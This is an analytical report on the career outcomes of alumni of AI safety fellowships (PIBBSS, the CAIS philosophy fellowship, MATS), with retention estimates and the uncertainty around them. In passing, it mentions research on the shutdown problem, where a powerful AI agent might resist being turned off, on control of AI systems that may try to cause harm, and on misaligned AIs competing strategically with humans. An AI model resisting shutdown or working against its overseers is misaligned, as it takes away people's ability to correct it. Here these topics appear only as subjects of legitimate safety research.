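This list is better evidence of access than of influence. Weil told The Cognitive Revolution that he had talked with the backers of another California bill, which would have given companies some protection from lawsuits if a private body certified them. He objected that this would leave bystanders without a remedy. The backers were somewhat open to strict liability for uncertified companies, but he didn't think the idea had made it into the bill.

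A coder could class Weil as a return based on his employer, a policy worker based on his dealings with legislators, or a bridge based on his teaching and publications. Bridge is the best label, because he publishes and teaches on AI from a post in law. Coding him as a return would lower the rate for the 18 fellows of 2023 by nearly six percentage points.

The organisers, Nora and Dusan, described Weil's move as a transition to AI alignment, whereas Weil distinguishes his governance and policy work from the alignment work that most fellows do. He recommends the program warmly, and disclosed in the interview that he sits on its board.

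### The 12 fellows of 2024

Looking up every fellow in a cohort partly avoids the problem of relying on chosen successes. The count below only begins to do this for the 2024 cohort, since it uses later public pages for four of the 12 fellows.

| Destination | Fellows from 2024 |
|---|---|
| Continued alignment work | 3 |
| Bridge | 1 |
| Policy, capabilities work or return | 0 |
| Not checked | 8 |

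Liokumovich is the bridge, and Clarke and Martinez Suñé are two of the three who continued in alignment work. The third is Aron Vallinder, a philosopher with a PhD from the London School of Economics. He had previously done research at the Forethought Foundation for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. His fellowship project studied indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have a reputation for helping others, and whether language models could develop the habit over time. Vallinder says he still works on how cooperation evolves among AI agents. The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, which features him with a collaborator from Google DeepMind, calls him an independent researcher.

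Vallinder changed direction less than Clarke did. PIBBSS said that the project fitted the direction of his existing work. His philosophical training was in decision theory and in how people should form beliefs, including socially, which is useful preparation for studying groups of agents that judge one another by reputation. Most programs count work on cooperation among AI systems as AI safety. A coder who reserved "alignment" for making a single model do what its user wants might exclude him, which would reduce the count from three to two.

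The count doesn't cover what the eight fellows in the last row did after the fellowship, so their place in that row doesn't mean that they left or were hard to find. Any of them could belong in the row above, so the zero there is uninformative too.

If the undated pages for Clarke, Martinez Suñé and Vallinder are still accurate, at least four of the 12 fellows (33%) have stayed, and all 12 may have. The four are a poor guide to the rest because they are all among the six fellows the organisers singled out for praise. The other six would be the most informative to look up next.

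## The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship

PIBBSS recruited philosophers such as Vallinder alongside biologists and physicists. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran a fellowship in 2023 for philosophers alone. Its staff thought that AI safety still relied on vague concepts and that philosophers were well suited to clarifying them. The staff named Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers on CAIS's *About Us* page as philosophers who had already helped develop the field.

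Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022), in *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, invited PhD students and postdocs to work on conceptual problems from January to August 2023. They offered a $60,000 grant and a housing stipend, and would cover student fees. The grant comes to about $8,600 a month, roughly twice the stipend for PIBBSS's summer 2026 fellowship. Professors could join too, and four did. In reply to readers' questions, the organisers said the program was full-time and fellows would have to do any unrelated research in their free time. One interested reader was unsure about taking seven months off a PhD.

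On its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page, CAIS said the program aimed to produce conceptual research that could guide technical work and to build the field, by which it meant encouraging research on AI safety among academic philosophers beyond the cohort. A fellow could serve both aims without changing jobs. The guest speakers included well-known philosophers, such as Shelly Kagan and L.A. Paul, and technical safety researchers, such as Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

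Open Philanthropy recommended a $1,433,000 grant for the fellowship. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) dates the award to February 2023, a month after the program was due to start. The money also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand inputs meant to make them fail) and for safety-related prizes at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. If all 12 fellows received the advertised $60,000, they received $720,000 in total, about half the grant. The funders' public descriptions don't break down the rest. If this grant was the program's only funding, the program cost less than $120,000 per fellow.

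### Where the 12 fellows went

CAIS published a short profile of each fellow. The cohort had four professors, one senior research fellow, four postdocs or recent PhDs, and three PhD students.

| Fellow | Position before the fellowship | Latest position on public record | AI safety work since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini | Assistant professor, Rutgers University–Newark | Rutgers University–Newark (May 2025) | Papers in 2025 |
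| Simon Goldstein | Associate professor, Australian Catholic University | University of Hong Kong (November 2025) | Papers in 2024 and 2025 |
| Elliott Thornley | Recent doctorate, Oxford | Postdoc, MIT (undated) | Article in 2026 |
| Nathaniel Sharadin | Assistant professor, University of Hong Kong | Same post (undated) | Not checked |
| William D'Alessandro | Postdoc, Munich | Assistant professor, William & Mary (June 2026) | Papers in 2024 and 2025 |
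| Robert Long | Recent PhD, New York University | Executive director, Eleos AI (March 2026) | Research on AI welfare |
| Jacqueline Harding | PhD student, Stanford | Stanford (May 2025) | Paper in 2025 |
| Nicholas Laskowski | Assistant professor, University of Maryland | Same post (March 2025) | Later projects on AI ethics |
| Dmitri Gallow | Senior research fellow, Australian Catholic University | Not checked | Not checked |
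| Mitchell Barrington | PhD student, University of Michigan | Not checked | Not checked |
| Frank Hong | Recent PhD, University of Southern California | Postdoc, University of Hong Kong (November 2024) | Not checked |
| Harry Lloyd | PhD student, Yale | Not checked | Not checked |

Only D'Alessandro's and Long's positions are dated to 2026, so some of the others may have changed positions since. Harding, for example, expected to finish her PhD this year.

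According to these records, eight of the 12 stayed at universities and one, Long, went to a nonprofit. The records don't show where the other three went. Seven of the eight at universities were clearly still in philosophy, but it is unclear whether Thornley's post at MIT is. None of the positions in the table is at an AI company, although the table lists only main jobs and would miss a part-time role at one.

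Five fellows (Kirk-Giannini, Goldstein, Thornley, D'Alessandro and Harding) have published work on AI safety since 2023 beyond the drafts they wrote during the program. Counting Long, at least six of the 12 fellows continued. There is no clear case of a fellow who stopped publishing on the subject, but finding one would require searching the other six fellows' publications. One of those six, Laskowski, went on to new questions about AI, including whether a machine could have an artificial moral conscience, according to MINT Lab's *Nick Laskowski* page.

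Thornley seems to have changed subject more than most. Several of the earlier papers on the University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley* page are about population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. At CAIS he worked on the shutdown problem, which is how to ensure that a powerful AI agent never resists being turned off. On the Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley* page, he proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent would have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, so it would have no reason to work to prevent either. After the fellowship he held a postdoc at Oxford, then moved to MIT, and in June 2026 he published *Risk-Averse AIs* with the philosopher William MacAskill, according to Forethought's *Elliott Thornley* page. He describes his work as designing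 and training artificial agents, so he has probably moved into alignment altogether.

Goldstein kept a philosophy post. His main field before AI was philosophical logic, according to Forethought's *Simon Goldstein* page, and he now studies what economic and legal institutions would suit a future with advanced AI. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argued that AI systems with goals people don't want would end up competing strategically with humans, much as hostile states do with each other, and that existing legal institutions are unprepared for this.

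Two fellows reached different conclusions about rule-based ethics. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argued that training AI systems never to do certain things, however much good might come of them, could in principle help with many safety problems. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argued that giving an AI system good moral rules is a less dependable route to safe behavior than many people assume. Deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties rather than by results alone, looks like a natural choice for AI because it is popular, relatively easy to implement and committed to avoiding harm. CAIS had set up the fellowship to produce this sort of conceptual argument.

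Long had worked on AI sentience before and during the program. Eleos AI, the nonprofit he now runs, studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing or deserve moral consideration. Whether this work counts as AI safety depends on how one defines the term, which another fellow has written about.

### Kirk-Giannini at Rutgers

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini is the clearest example of a fellow who kept a philosophy post and continued to publish on AI risk. He joined Rutgers University–Newark as an assistant professor in 2019, with interests in the philosophy of language, the philosophy of religion, decision theory and logic. According to Rutgers, he had turned some of his research toward AI, big data and ethics as a graduate student, before the fellowship. The fellowship may have given him time to concentrate on AI's dangers.

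The Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* page lists two papers he wrote with Goldstein in those seven months. In one, published in the journal *AI & Society*, they argue that "language agents" reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. These are AI agents that use a language model to reason and that act on something like beliefs and desires. The other, *The Polarity Problem*, was part of his work on cooperation and conflict between future AI systems. He also wrote for the general public, including a *Boston Globe* article with Harding on AI's present and future harms.

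His later papers, two of them written with people from the same cohort, suggest that his interest in AI safety outlasted the seven-month fellowship. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the areas of AI safety where philosophers have contributed most or could do so. These include corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it) and scalable oversight (supervising systems that become much more capable than their designers). The review could help philosophers who have never worked on AI enter the field.

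In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) considered a simple definition of AI safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. They argued that this conflicts with some of the ways safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. The definition also affects the count of alumni who stayed in the field. Much of the work of Long's organisation would fall outside it, because the organisation is concerned largely with the interests of AI systems themselves, and so would some of Kirk-Giannini's own work on AI wellbeing. Without Long, the number of fellows who clearly continued falls from six to five (42%).

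Kirk-Giannini connects the two fields by publishing on AI safety from a post in philosophy. His most direct attempt to interest other philosophers was a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, an established journal, which he edited with Dan Hendrycks, the founder of CAIS.

### The special issue, and hiring in Hong Kong

A special issue collects papers on one theme, usually under guest editors. It gives philosophers a reason to write on that theme and a publication that hiring and promotion committees will recognise. A forum post on AI risk would do much less to help a philosopher get a permanent job.

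The editors set a deadline of November 1, 2023, and had received more than 30 papers by the end of that year, according to the Center for AI Safety's year-end review, *AISN #28* (2023). Even if each of the 12 fellows submitted one, more than 18 came from other people. This is the best evidence that the fellowship drew in philosophers who hadn't taken part, although some of them may have been writing about AI already and the editors presumably rejected many of the papers. They accepted D'Alessandro's article on deontology, which began as a fellowship draft in May 2023, appeared online in June 2024, and reached a numbered volume of the journal in 2025. That two-year gap is a reason not to judge a philosophy program by what its fellows publish in the first year.

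By late 2023 the fellows had started three workshops at leading philosophy conferences, and they received $50,000 to run a workshop for technical and conceptual safety researchers. Sharadin organised a meeting in Hong Kong on how to benchmark AI systems. Four fellows (D'Alessandro, Gallow, Harding and Laskowski) became affiliates of the MINT Lab, which the philosopher Seth Lazar leads at the Australian National University. According to MINT Lab's *Seth Lazar* page, his research covers safety as well as the moral and political philosophy of AI.

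Hiring is a better sign that a discipline has accepted a subject, because a department commits its own money and posts. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) is the strongest example here. Sharadin already worked there, Hong arrived as a postdoc, and Goldstein moved there in January 2024. *Goldstein from Dianoia/ACU to Hong Kong* (2023), a notice on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, lists AI safety as one of his three fields, with epistemology and the philosophy of language. HKU also has a research group, the AI&Humanity-Lab, founded by Cappelen. In *Philosophy of AI*, he describes a new master's program in AI, ethics and society that he directs there.

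CAIS deserves little of the credit for this. Cappelen wasn't a fellow, and HKU funded his lab. Goldstein had his own reason to leave Australia, since his university was about to disband the institute where he worked. More likely, HKU was building up the philosophy of AI anyway, and the fellowship had produced some suitable candidates or given them more work to show. There is also some sign of debate there beyond the former fellows. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a 2025 paper in which Cappelen, Goldstein and John Hawthorne reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI.

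D'Alessandro's job at William & Mary is weaker evidence because he describes himself as a philosopher of science, mathematics and AI, and the college could have hired him mainly for the first two. The effect of fellows' teaching is even harder to assess. Students can study the ethics of AI in HKU's master's program, but this doesn't show that a fellow's course persuaded any of them to work on safety. CAIS does not appear to have published how many courses its fellows have taught or how many students followed them into the subject.

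### A loss to alignment, or the point of the program

The outcome is disappointing for someone who wants as many people as possible working on alignment full time. Philosophy professors have to teach and sit on committees, and they can drop AI for another subject whenever they like. Other philosophers have found work at AI companies. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) lists four at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind, and an update in July added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". Long is the only 2023 fellow in the post.

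But the other 11 may be missing because the post covers only non-academic work, which excludes fellows with only university jobs. The list was also far from complete, and readers added more than a dozen names in the comments. The post does show that AI companies were hiring philosophers by 2026, so some of the fellows who stayed in universities may have had a real alternative.

One argument that the program succeeded is that CAIS wanted conceptual research and more interest in AI safety among academic philosophers, and people with university posts are well placed to provide both. They can also supervise PhD students. An academic job isn't strictly necessary for keeping academic philosophy and AI safety connected. Hendrycks co-edited the special issue from a nonprofit, and Lederman plans to continue teaching at New York University. Still, a department that employs someone who works on AI risk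 is likely to expose more of its students and staff to the subject than one whose specialist has left.

This second reading fits the program's aims better, and it would be unfair to fault CAIS for not moving people it had never asked to move. But the reading holds only if the fellows keep writing about AI, which at least half of them have done. It also leaves open whether their papers were useful to anyone building or testing AI systems. CAIS hoped that new concepts would guide technical research, but its public results are mostly paper counts, which rose from 18 to 21 by the end of 2023 and to more than 25 by 2026. A list of technical projects that had used one of those papers would be better evidence of the fellowship's value to alignment than a higher count.

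### No second philosophy cohort

CAIS does not appear to have run the philosophy fellowship again, though the organisers said before the first one that they would be excited to repeat it the following year if all went well. CAIS has given no public reason. Poor results seem an unlikely reason, since CAIS has described the fellowship as a success, but that is its own assessment. Money, staff time and a change of priorities are all possible.

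The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) next program of this kind, the AI and Society Fellowship, ran from June 1 to August 21, 2026 and was for scholars in economics, law, international relations and "adjacent disciplines". CAIS called it the first iteration and said it built on the philosophy fellowship. The organisers said they wanted people trained to think about markets, legal systems and international politics, but did not explain why they had stopped recruiting specifically from philosophy.

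The new fellowship is less than half as long and more openly designed for people who will return to their departments. CAIS offers fellows room to "pivot research agendas toward AI", and it accepts a course or lecture series for others in their discipline as the result of their summer's work. One place went to Christian Turner, an associate professor of law, according to the University of Georgia School of Law's notice *Turner, Christian*. He had already spent a week in Tbilisi training university staff in AI.

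## MATS: surveys of alumni from mixed backgrounds

PIBBSS and CAIS sought out people from other disciplines. MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for about three months, admits some of these people without specifically seeking them. It is a useful comparison because it has published more about its alumni than most programs have.

MATS ran its first program in the winter of 2021–22. The name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. Its chief executive, Ryan Kidd, came from physics, in which he began a PhD at the University of Queensland in 2017 and finished it in 2023. Partway through, he took part in the MATS pilot and then joined the staff, as he explained in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that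 MATS sponsors. He has stayed in AI safety, although he wouldn't be included in a count of researchers.

### Who MATS admits

Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, answered critics who thought programs like his were expanding the field too fast. At the time, MATS described its median scholar as a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. About 10% of scholars were postdocs. The ideal applicant had done technical research, which could be in neuroscience, and already knew as much about alignment as an introductory course teaches. Many of the first PIBBSS fellows, by contrast, arrived knowing little or nothing about AI risk.

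A large minority of MATS scholars were already heading into alignment research. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked the 63 scholars of winter 2023–24 what they would probably have done that winter without MATS. Of these, 24% said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said they would have done it with one, and 21% said they would have worked outside alignment at a technology company. People who would have done alignment research anyway are likely to stay in it, so MATS should have higher retention than a program that recruits ecologists, even if both train people equally well.

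MATS fellows also tend to be early in their careers. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that their median age is 27, that about 15% have a PhD, and that 20% have not finished a bachelor's degree. Few, then, probably have a professorship to return to, as the law professor and the mathematician at PIBBSS did. MATS may be widening its intake, since in 2026 it invited people from "a wide range of backgrounds and career stages" and added a biosecurity track.

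MATS does not appear to have published outcomes by home discipline for any year. In its 2024 survey, 40% of respondents had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD, but the published results don't include degree subjects or show whether people with PhDs stayed more often. The figures below therefore cover a mixed group in which people trained in computing probably outnumber physicists and neuroscientists.

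### The 2024 survey

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%. The headcounts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Current work | Share of respondents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on alignment or control | 49% | 35 |
| Doing alignment research independently | 29% | 21 |
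| Working or interning on capabilities | 1.4% | 1 |
| Anything else | 21% | 15 |

("Control" here means ways of using an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm.) The first two rows add up to 78%, the figure MATS put at the top of its report. MATS pooled people who had finished the program less than a year earlier with people who had finished about two years earlier, so the figure doesn't measure retention at one fixed time after the program.

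More than a third of those who stayed were independent researchers. Some of them were presumably doing good alignment research, but independent work often depends on short grants. Counting only people with a position would put retention among respondents at 49%.

Even the 49% probably includes some people without an ordinary job. Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. If the same share of everyone who got past the first round accepted one, about 25 people found a job this way, ten fewer than the 35 who said they were working or interning on alignment or control. Founders may account for part of the gap, since one respondent was starting a for-profit safety company, and students may account for more of it.

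The survey gives examples of people in universities but doesn't count them. One respondent had returned to a PhD at Imperial and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project, which would make the PhD itself alignment research. Another was a postdoc working on "non-alignment topics" who still thought about alignment in their spare time. Like the hypothetical neuroscientist, the postdoc is better counted as a return unless that thinking leads to something other people can read.

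MATS would not necessarily consider either of them a loss. In 2023 it held that alumni who return to academia or industry still count as successes if they do more work relevant to alignment, or gain skills that later get them hired to do it. This standard is reasonable for a training program, but it makes failure hard to identify, because almost any technical job builds skills that a safety team might one day want.

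Some alumni had started to connect alignment with other research communities. In reply to an open question about other results of the program, one reported getting more people interested in alignment at their university, where their adviser was about to teach a course on safety. Another had organised two conferences on alignment and singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Liokumovich worked on at PIBBSS. An alumnus in the American government wanted to continue working on AI policy. If this person chose neither of the alignment categories, the 78% figure slightly understates retention.

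### One person in capabilities, or three, or five

MATS corrected its figure for alumni doing capabilities work from 7% (five people) to 1.4% (one of 72). It found that two of the five had not completed the program before winter 2023–24 and so fell outside the survey. Two others had first answered in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics.

Adding the two late answers would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS argued that this would be misleading, because several other alumni of the same programs had also replied in or after September and were not in the figures either. It would indeed be wrong to add only the late replies that mention capabilities. But only one of the 72 replies in the main survey period came from someone working on capabilities, compared with two of what seems to have been a much smaller number of late replies. People in capabilities may be slower to answer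 a survey from a safety program, or less willing to answer at all. That would be unsurprising, but two people are too few to establish it.

MATS also published how the three described their jobs. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which is capabilities work on almost any definition. Another did "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic and so resembles the hypothetical physicist who splits his week between the two. The third was working at an incubator on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, and it is unclear why this person chose the capabilities category. Someone classifying the jobs by written rules might have put only one or two of the three in capabilities.

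Safety staff at frontier labs were similarly hard to classify. MATS told a reader that they had generally chosen the alignment category and that some had chosen capabilities as well. Because respondents classified themselves, two people with the same job could easily have given different answers.

### Between 36% and 90%

If 72 replies are a 46% response rate, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not reply. Of the 157, 56 are known to have been doing alignment work. The table shows what retention would be under different assumptions about the nonrespondents.

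| Share of non-respondents who stayed | Alumni who stayed | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 36% |
| A quarter | 77 | 49% |
| Half | 99 | 63% |
| 78%, the same as respondents | 122 | 78% |
| All | 141 | 90% |

Some of the 85 non-respondents must have stayed, if only because busy researchers also ignore surveys, and some must have left, so the middle rows are more useful than the extremes. Retention was below half only if fewer than about 27% of non-respondents had stayed, which is unlikely given that 78% of respondents had. The share of early MATS alumni still in alignment in 2024 was probably more than half but somewhat below 78%.

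The same calculation reveals very little about how many alumni went into capabilities. The one known person out of 157 is 0.6%, but the figure would be 55% if every non-respondent had also gone into capabilities. Nobody thinks it was close to 55%, but the survey alone rules out very little, and a modest number of capabilities researchers among the non-respondents could make the figure several times higher than 0.6%.

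### The 2024 extension cohort

Scholars can apply for an extension after the main program. In 2024, MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants for an extension from April to July. To be accepted, scholars needed their mentor's endorsement, a research plan that reviewers rated highly, and their own funding, usually a grant. They were therefore a selected group, with more reason than most to stay in the field.

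About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed or interviewed 18 of the 36. Of these, 11 were working full time on AI safety, and another four were doing some safety-related work. The remaining three had not found a job by December 2024.

The 61% is lower than the 78% from the earlier survey, but it counts only full-time work. Including the four who did some safety work raises it to 83%. The 61% also covers only half the cohort, so the true share could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the other 18 were working full time on safety, to 81%, if all of them were.

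According to the retrospective's summary, only one of the 18 (6%) was at a technical safety organisation, while six were doing independent research and four were in PhD programs. A later section says about 17% had found work at established organisations, perhaps because it includes employers outside safety. MATS doesn't say what the four PhDs were about, so it's unclear whether any of these students who came from another discipline had stayed in alignment or gone back to their old field.

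Most of these scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. One person joined a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety. Academic plans worked out better, and two people entered or continued the PhD they had named as their first choice. It was therefore difficult in 2024 to move from a fellowship into a permanent safety job, even with a mentor's backing and four extra months of research, and a biologist who had a laboratory job available would have had an easier option than most of these scholars did.

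### The later figure of 80%

MATS's more recent figures are higher but less detailed. In its call for applicants in autumn 2025, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the area. MATS repeated both figures, with the same cut-off, in one version of its call for summer 2026.

Some sources omit the cut-off. Another version of MATS's summer 2026 call mentions 446 fellows and says that "about 80% of alumni" now work directly in AI safety or security. In his interview, Kidd applied the 80% to all 446 and described the jobs as permanent, but added that some of these people were independent researchers living on grants, who don't have permanent jobs in the usual sense. The version with the cut-off is safer to quote, because people who finished in late 2025 had hardly had time to settle into a job.

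Kidd also thought that about 98% of alumni were employed in some capacity, whereas 17% of the extension scholars who replied (only three people) had no job after five months. Both figures could be right if most people find work within a year or two.

It is unclear how MATS arrived at 80%. When a reader asked in 2024 how many alumni had gone to frontier labs, MATS replied that its survey data were incomplete, and that it was looking up where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information, and would share the results separately. The 80% may come from that work. If so, it avoids the problem of survey non-response but still depends on the information in public profiles and how MATS classified it. MATS does not appear to have published the results by person or by category, or a full report on alumni outcomes in 2025 or 2026.

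If the 80% figure is right, it suggests that the true figure in 2024 was in the upper part of the 36–90% range. But the 80% figure comes from recruitment notices and describes a larger group at a later date.

PIBBSS and MATS both list Simplex among the organisations their alumni founded, so adding up the programs' figures would count it twice.

### Eight safety jobs for every capabilities job

The most recent MATS figure on capabilities comes from a comment on Asya Bergal's forum post *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). The post argues that programs that bring people into work on AI risk have been very effective and that too few people want to run them. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds MATS. One reader asked how much such programs also bring people into capabilities work and so speed up the arrival of powerful AI. Another replied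 by citing the 2024 survey, in which about three people worked in capabilities for every hundred employed in alignment.

A later comment gave the ratio of alumni in safety roles to those in capabilities roles as 8 to 1, based on "longitudinal MATS career data". Kidd almost certainly wrote it, since the writer refers to "our alumni" and revises an estimate from Kidd's 2023 post. The data do not appear to be public, and the writer doesn't say how many alumni they cover, when MATS last updated them, whether independent researchers count, or how MATS classifies people with mixed jobs.

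The new ratio is less favorable than the one from the 2024 survey, but how much less depends on how one calculates the latter.

| Data | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey, with independent researchers | 56 | 1 | 56 to 1 |
| 2024 survey, without independent researchers | 35 | 1 | 35 to 1 |
| The same, plus the two late capabilities answers | 35 | 3 | About 12 to 1 |
| 2026 comment | Not given | Not given | 8 to 1 |

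(The third row is unfair to MATS, because it leaves out late replies from people in safety.)

Missing replies could explain the whole difference. If the non-respondents in 2024 were employed in alignment at the same rate as the respondents, about 76 of the 157 alumni were. A ratio of 8 to 1 would then require nine or ten alumni in capabilities. The survey found one, so eight or nine of the 85 non-respondents, about one in ten, would have had to work in capabilities. That is quite plausible, since alumni might find it awkward to tell a safety program that they now work on pretraining.

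Alumni may also have changed jobs since 2024, or later cohorts may have gone more often to frontier labs, where moving from a safety team to another team is presumably easier than moving from a nonprofit. Without the data, there is no way to choose between these explanations. The 8 to 1 ratio is the better figure for now because it is more recent, probably doesn't depend on who answered a survey, and comes from someone with no incentive to make the number look worse.

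If the ratio and the 80% describe the same alumni, about 10% of them work on capabilities, roughly seven times the share in the 2024 survey. Among all 446 fellows, that would be about 45 people.

### What ratio would make a program harmful

People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether eight more safety researchers justify one more capabilities researcher, mostly because they differ on how much good the eight do and how much harm the one does.

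In 2023, MATS estimated that adding one typical scholar to safety work would offset adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers work on things that hardly matter for dangerous AI, such as image generation, and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. By this estimate, a program that sent ten people into capabilities for each one it sent into safety would roughly break even. The 2026 comment puts the break-even point at about one safety researcher per 100 in capabilities, but adds that 1 to 10 "isn't crazy".

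MATS is very far from either point. With eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, it does net harm only if one capabilities researcher does more harm than eight safety researchers do good. The comment implies that one capabilities researcher does about a hundredth as much harm as one safety researcher does good, so a critic's estimate of the harm would have to be about 800 times higher to reach that threshold.

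Another commenter defended MATS with a hypothetical example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which the commenter considered much better. This argument works if the goal is to advance safety research relative to capabilities research. It is less convincing to someone who mainly wants to delay powerful AI, because capabilities research still gains 500 people.

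Several objections under Bergal's post apply whatever the ratio. One is that some safety work should count as capabilities work. Techniques that make today's systems reliably do what people ask also make them more useful, and might speed up capabilities without helping to control much more powerful systems later. Kidd partly agrees. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work" and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. This method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and it helped turn language models into popular products. Kidd was undecided about whether it had sped up capabilities unnecessarily. If the two kinds of work are this hard to separate, a ratio of 8 to 1 is a better measure of people's job titles than of the effects of their work.

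Another objection is that a few exceptional people could dominate the record. One commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, products of earlier efforts to get people working on AI risk, and that counting them would probably make the overall record strongly negative. Others replied that anyone who blames those efforts for the labs must also credit them with the wider movement concerned about AI risk, without which the world would understand the dangers less well and have less useful time to prepare. MATS's break-even estimates can't settle this disagreement because they are about typical researchers. An alumnus who founded a frontier lab would count as one person in the ratio but could outweigh hundreds of others.

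Another proposal was to judge programs by the incentives their alumni end up with. A program would be bad if it mostly put people where the pressure is to build more powerful AI, and good if it put them where the job is to help others understand what is happening. By that standard, a safety researcher at a frontier lab might count against a program, although the 2024 survey would normally have recorded the same person as working on alignment. Applying the standard would require knowing how many alumni work at frontier labs in any role, the breakdown the reader asked MATS for in 2024.

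The argument changes somewhat for people from other disciplines. In 2023, MATS also defended itself by saying that most of its scholars would have gone into AI or machine learning anyway. A computer science student who joins a pretraining team after MATS may have already been heading there, in which case the program added little to capabilities. That defense would not apply to a neuroscientist who had never considered working on AI before her PIBBSS fellowship. The program would be responsible for most of the harm if she went into pretraining, and for most of the benefit if she went into alignment. The ratio for people like her could be better or worse than 8 to 1, and MATS could probably calculate it from the career data it already has.

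## A dataset of 647 alumni from nine fellowships

The retention figures for MATS alumni came from MATS itself. Christopher Clay, a mathematics student at Bristol, has looked at MATS, PIBBSS and seven other fellowships from the outside. His forum post *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of 647 people he built from LinkedIn profiles that mention one of the nine.

Clay wanted "late-stage" fellowships, meaning ones that could lead directly to a job, and admits that his selection was somewhat arbitrary. MATS accounts for 218 profiles, about a third of the total. GovAI, a fellowship in AI governance, accounts for 118. The rest come from ERA in Cambridge (84), Pivotal in London (67), Talos, which prepares people for policy careers in Europe (62), Apart (52), PIBBSS (31), Tarbell, which is for journalists (21), and IAPS, an AI policy institute (12). These numbers add up to 665 rather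 than 647, presumably because people who did two fellowships appear under both.

Only PIBBSS set out to recruit from other disciplines, although other programs also take some people from them. For example, Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* mentions a physics PhD among its fellows.

### When Clay collected the data, and how many people are missing

Clay compiled the dataset over a summer, almost certainly that of 2025. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programs, calls it the largest alumni dataset in the field but dates Clay's post to January 2024. That would put the work in the summer of 2023, but MATS had only about 157 alumni then, including that summer's cohort, and Clay found 218 MATS alumni on LinkedIn alone. The post was online by February 2026, so "January 2024" may be a typo for January 2026.

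Clay estimates that his dataset covers between a third and a half of all alumni, because he could include only people who list the fellowship on LinkedIn. He doesn't explain how he got those fractions, but the programs' own totals suggest that a half is about right. MATS counted 446 fellows in a call for its summer 2026 program, so the 218 in Clay's dataset would be 49% of them. PIBBSS probably had between 60 and 73 fellows by the end of 2025, so his 31 would be 42% to 52%. Coverage of Talos may be better. According to Thomas-Walters, Talos has reported an outcome for 83 alumni, and Clay's 62 profiles would be 75% of them.

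### How reliable is the 80%?

Clay's preliminary estimate is that about 80% of the 647 alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He cautioned that the result is only a rough indication because he produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide whose work counted as AI safety.

Clay had no formal definition of AI safety work. When a surprised reader asked how he had measured it, he said he had been "eyeballing it a bit". Even the careers staff in the study by Stayart and colleagues, who had written categories, often disagreed about job function. Clay worked alone and without written categories, so another person could easily have got a different figure from the same profiles.

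That figure might have been higher for people from other disciplines, since bridges are easy to mistake for people who left. If Liokumovich, the Toronto mathematician, is one of the 31 from PIBBSS, Clay could reasonably have made that mistake about him in the summer of 2025.

The dataset also includes people who were still in a fellowship, and so were almost by definition working on AI safety. Clay doesn't say how many there were. If there were 100 and he counted them all as working in the field, the rate for the other 547 would be 76%. With 200, it would be 71%. Including current participants probably inflates the overall rate, but most of the others would still be working in the field.

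The missing alumni matter much more. The table shows the same kind of bounds as for the MATS survey, if Clay's 80% is correct for the people he found.

| Share of alumni in the dataset | Retention if none of the others stayed | If 40% of the others stayed | If all of the others stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| A third | 27% | 53% | 93% |

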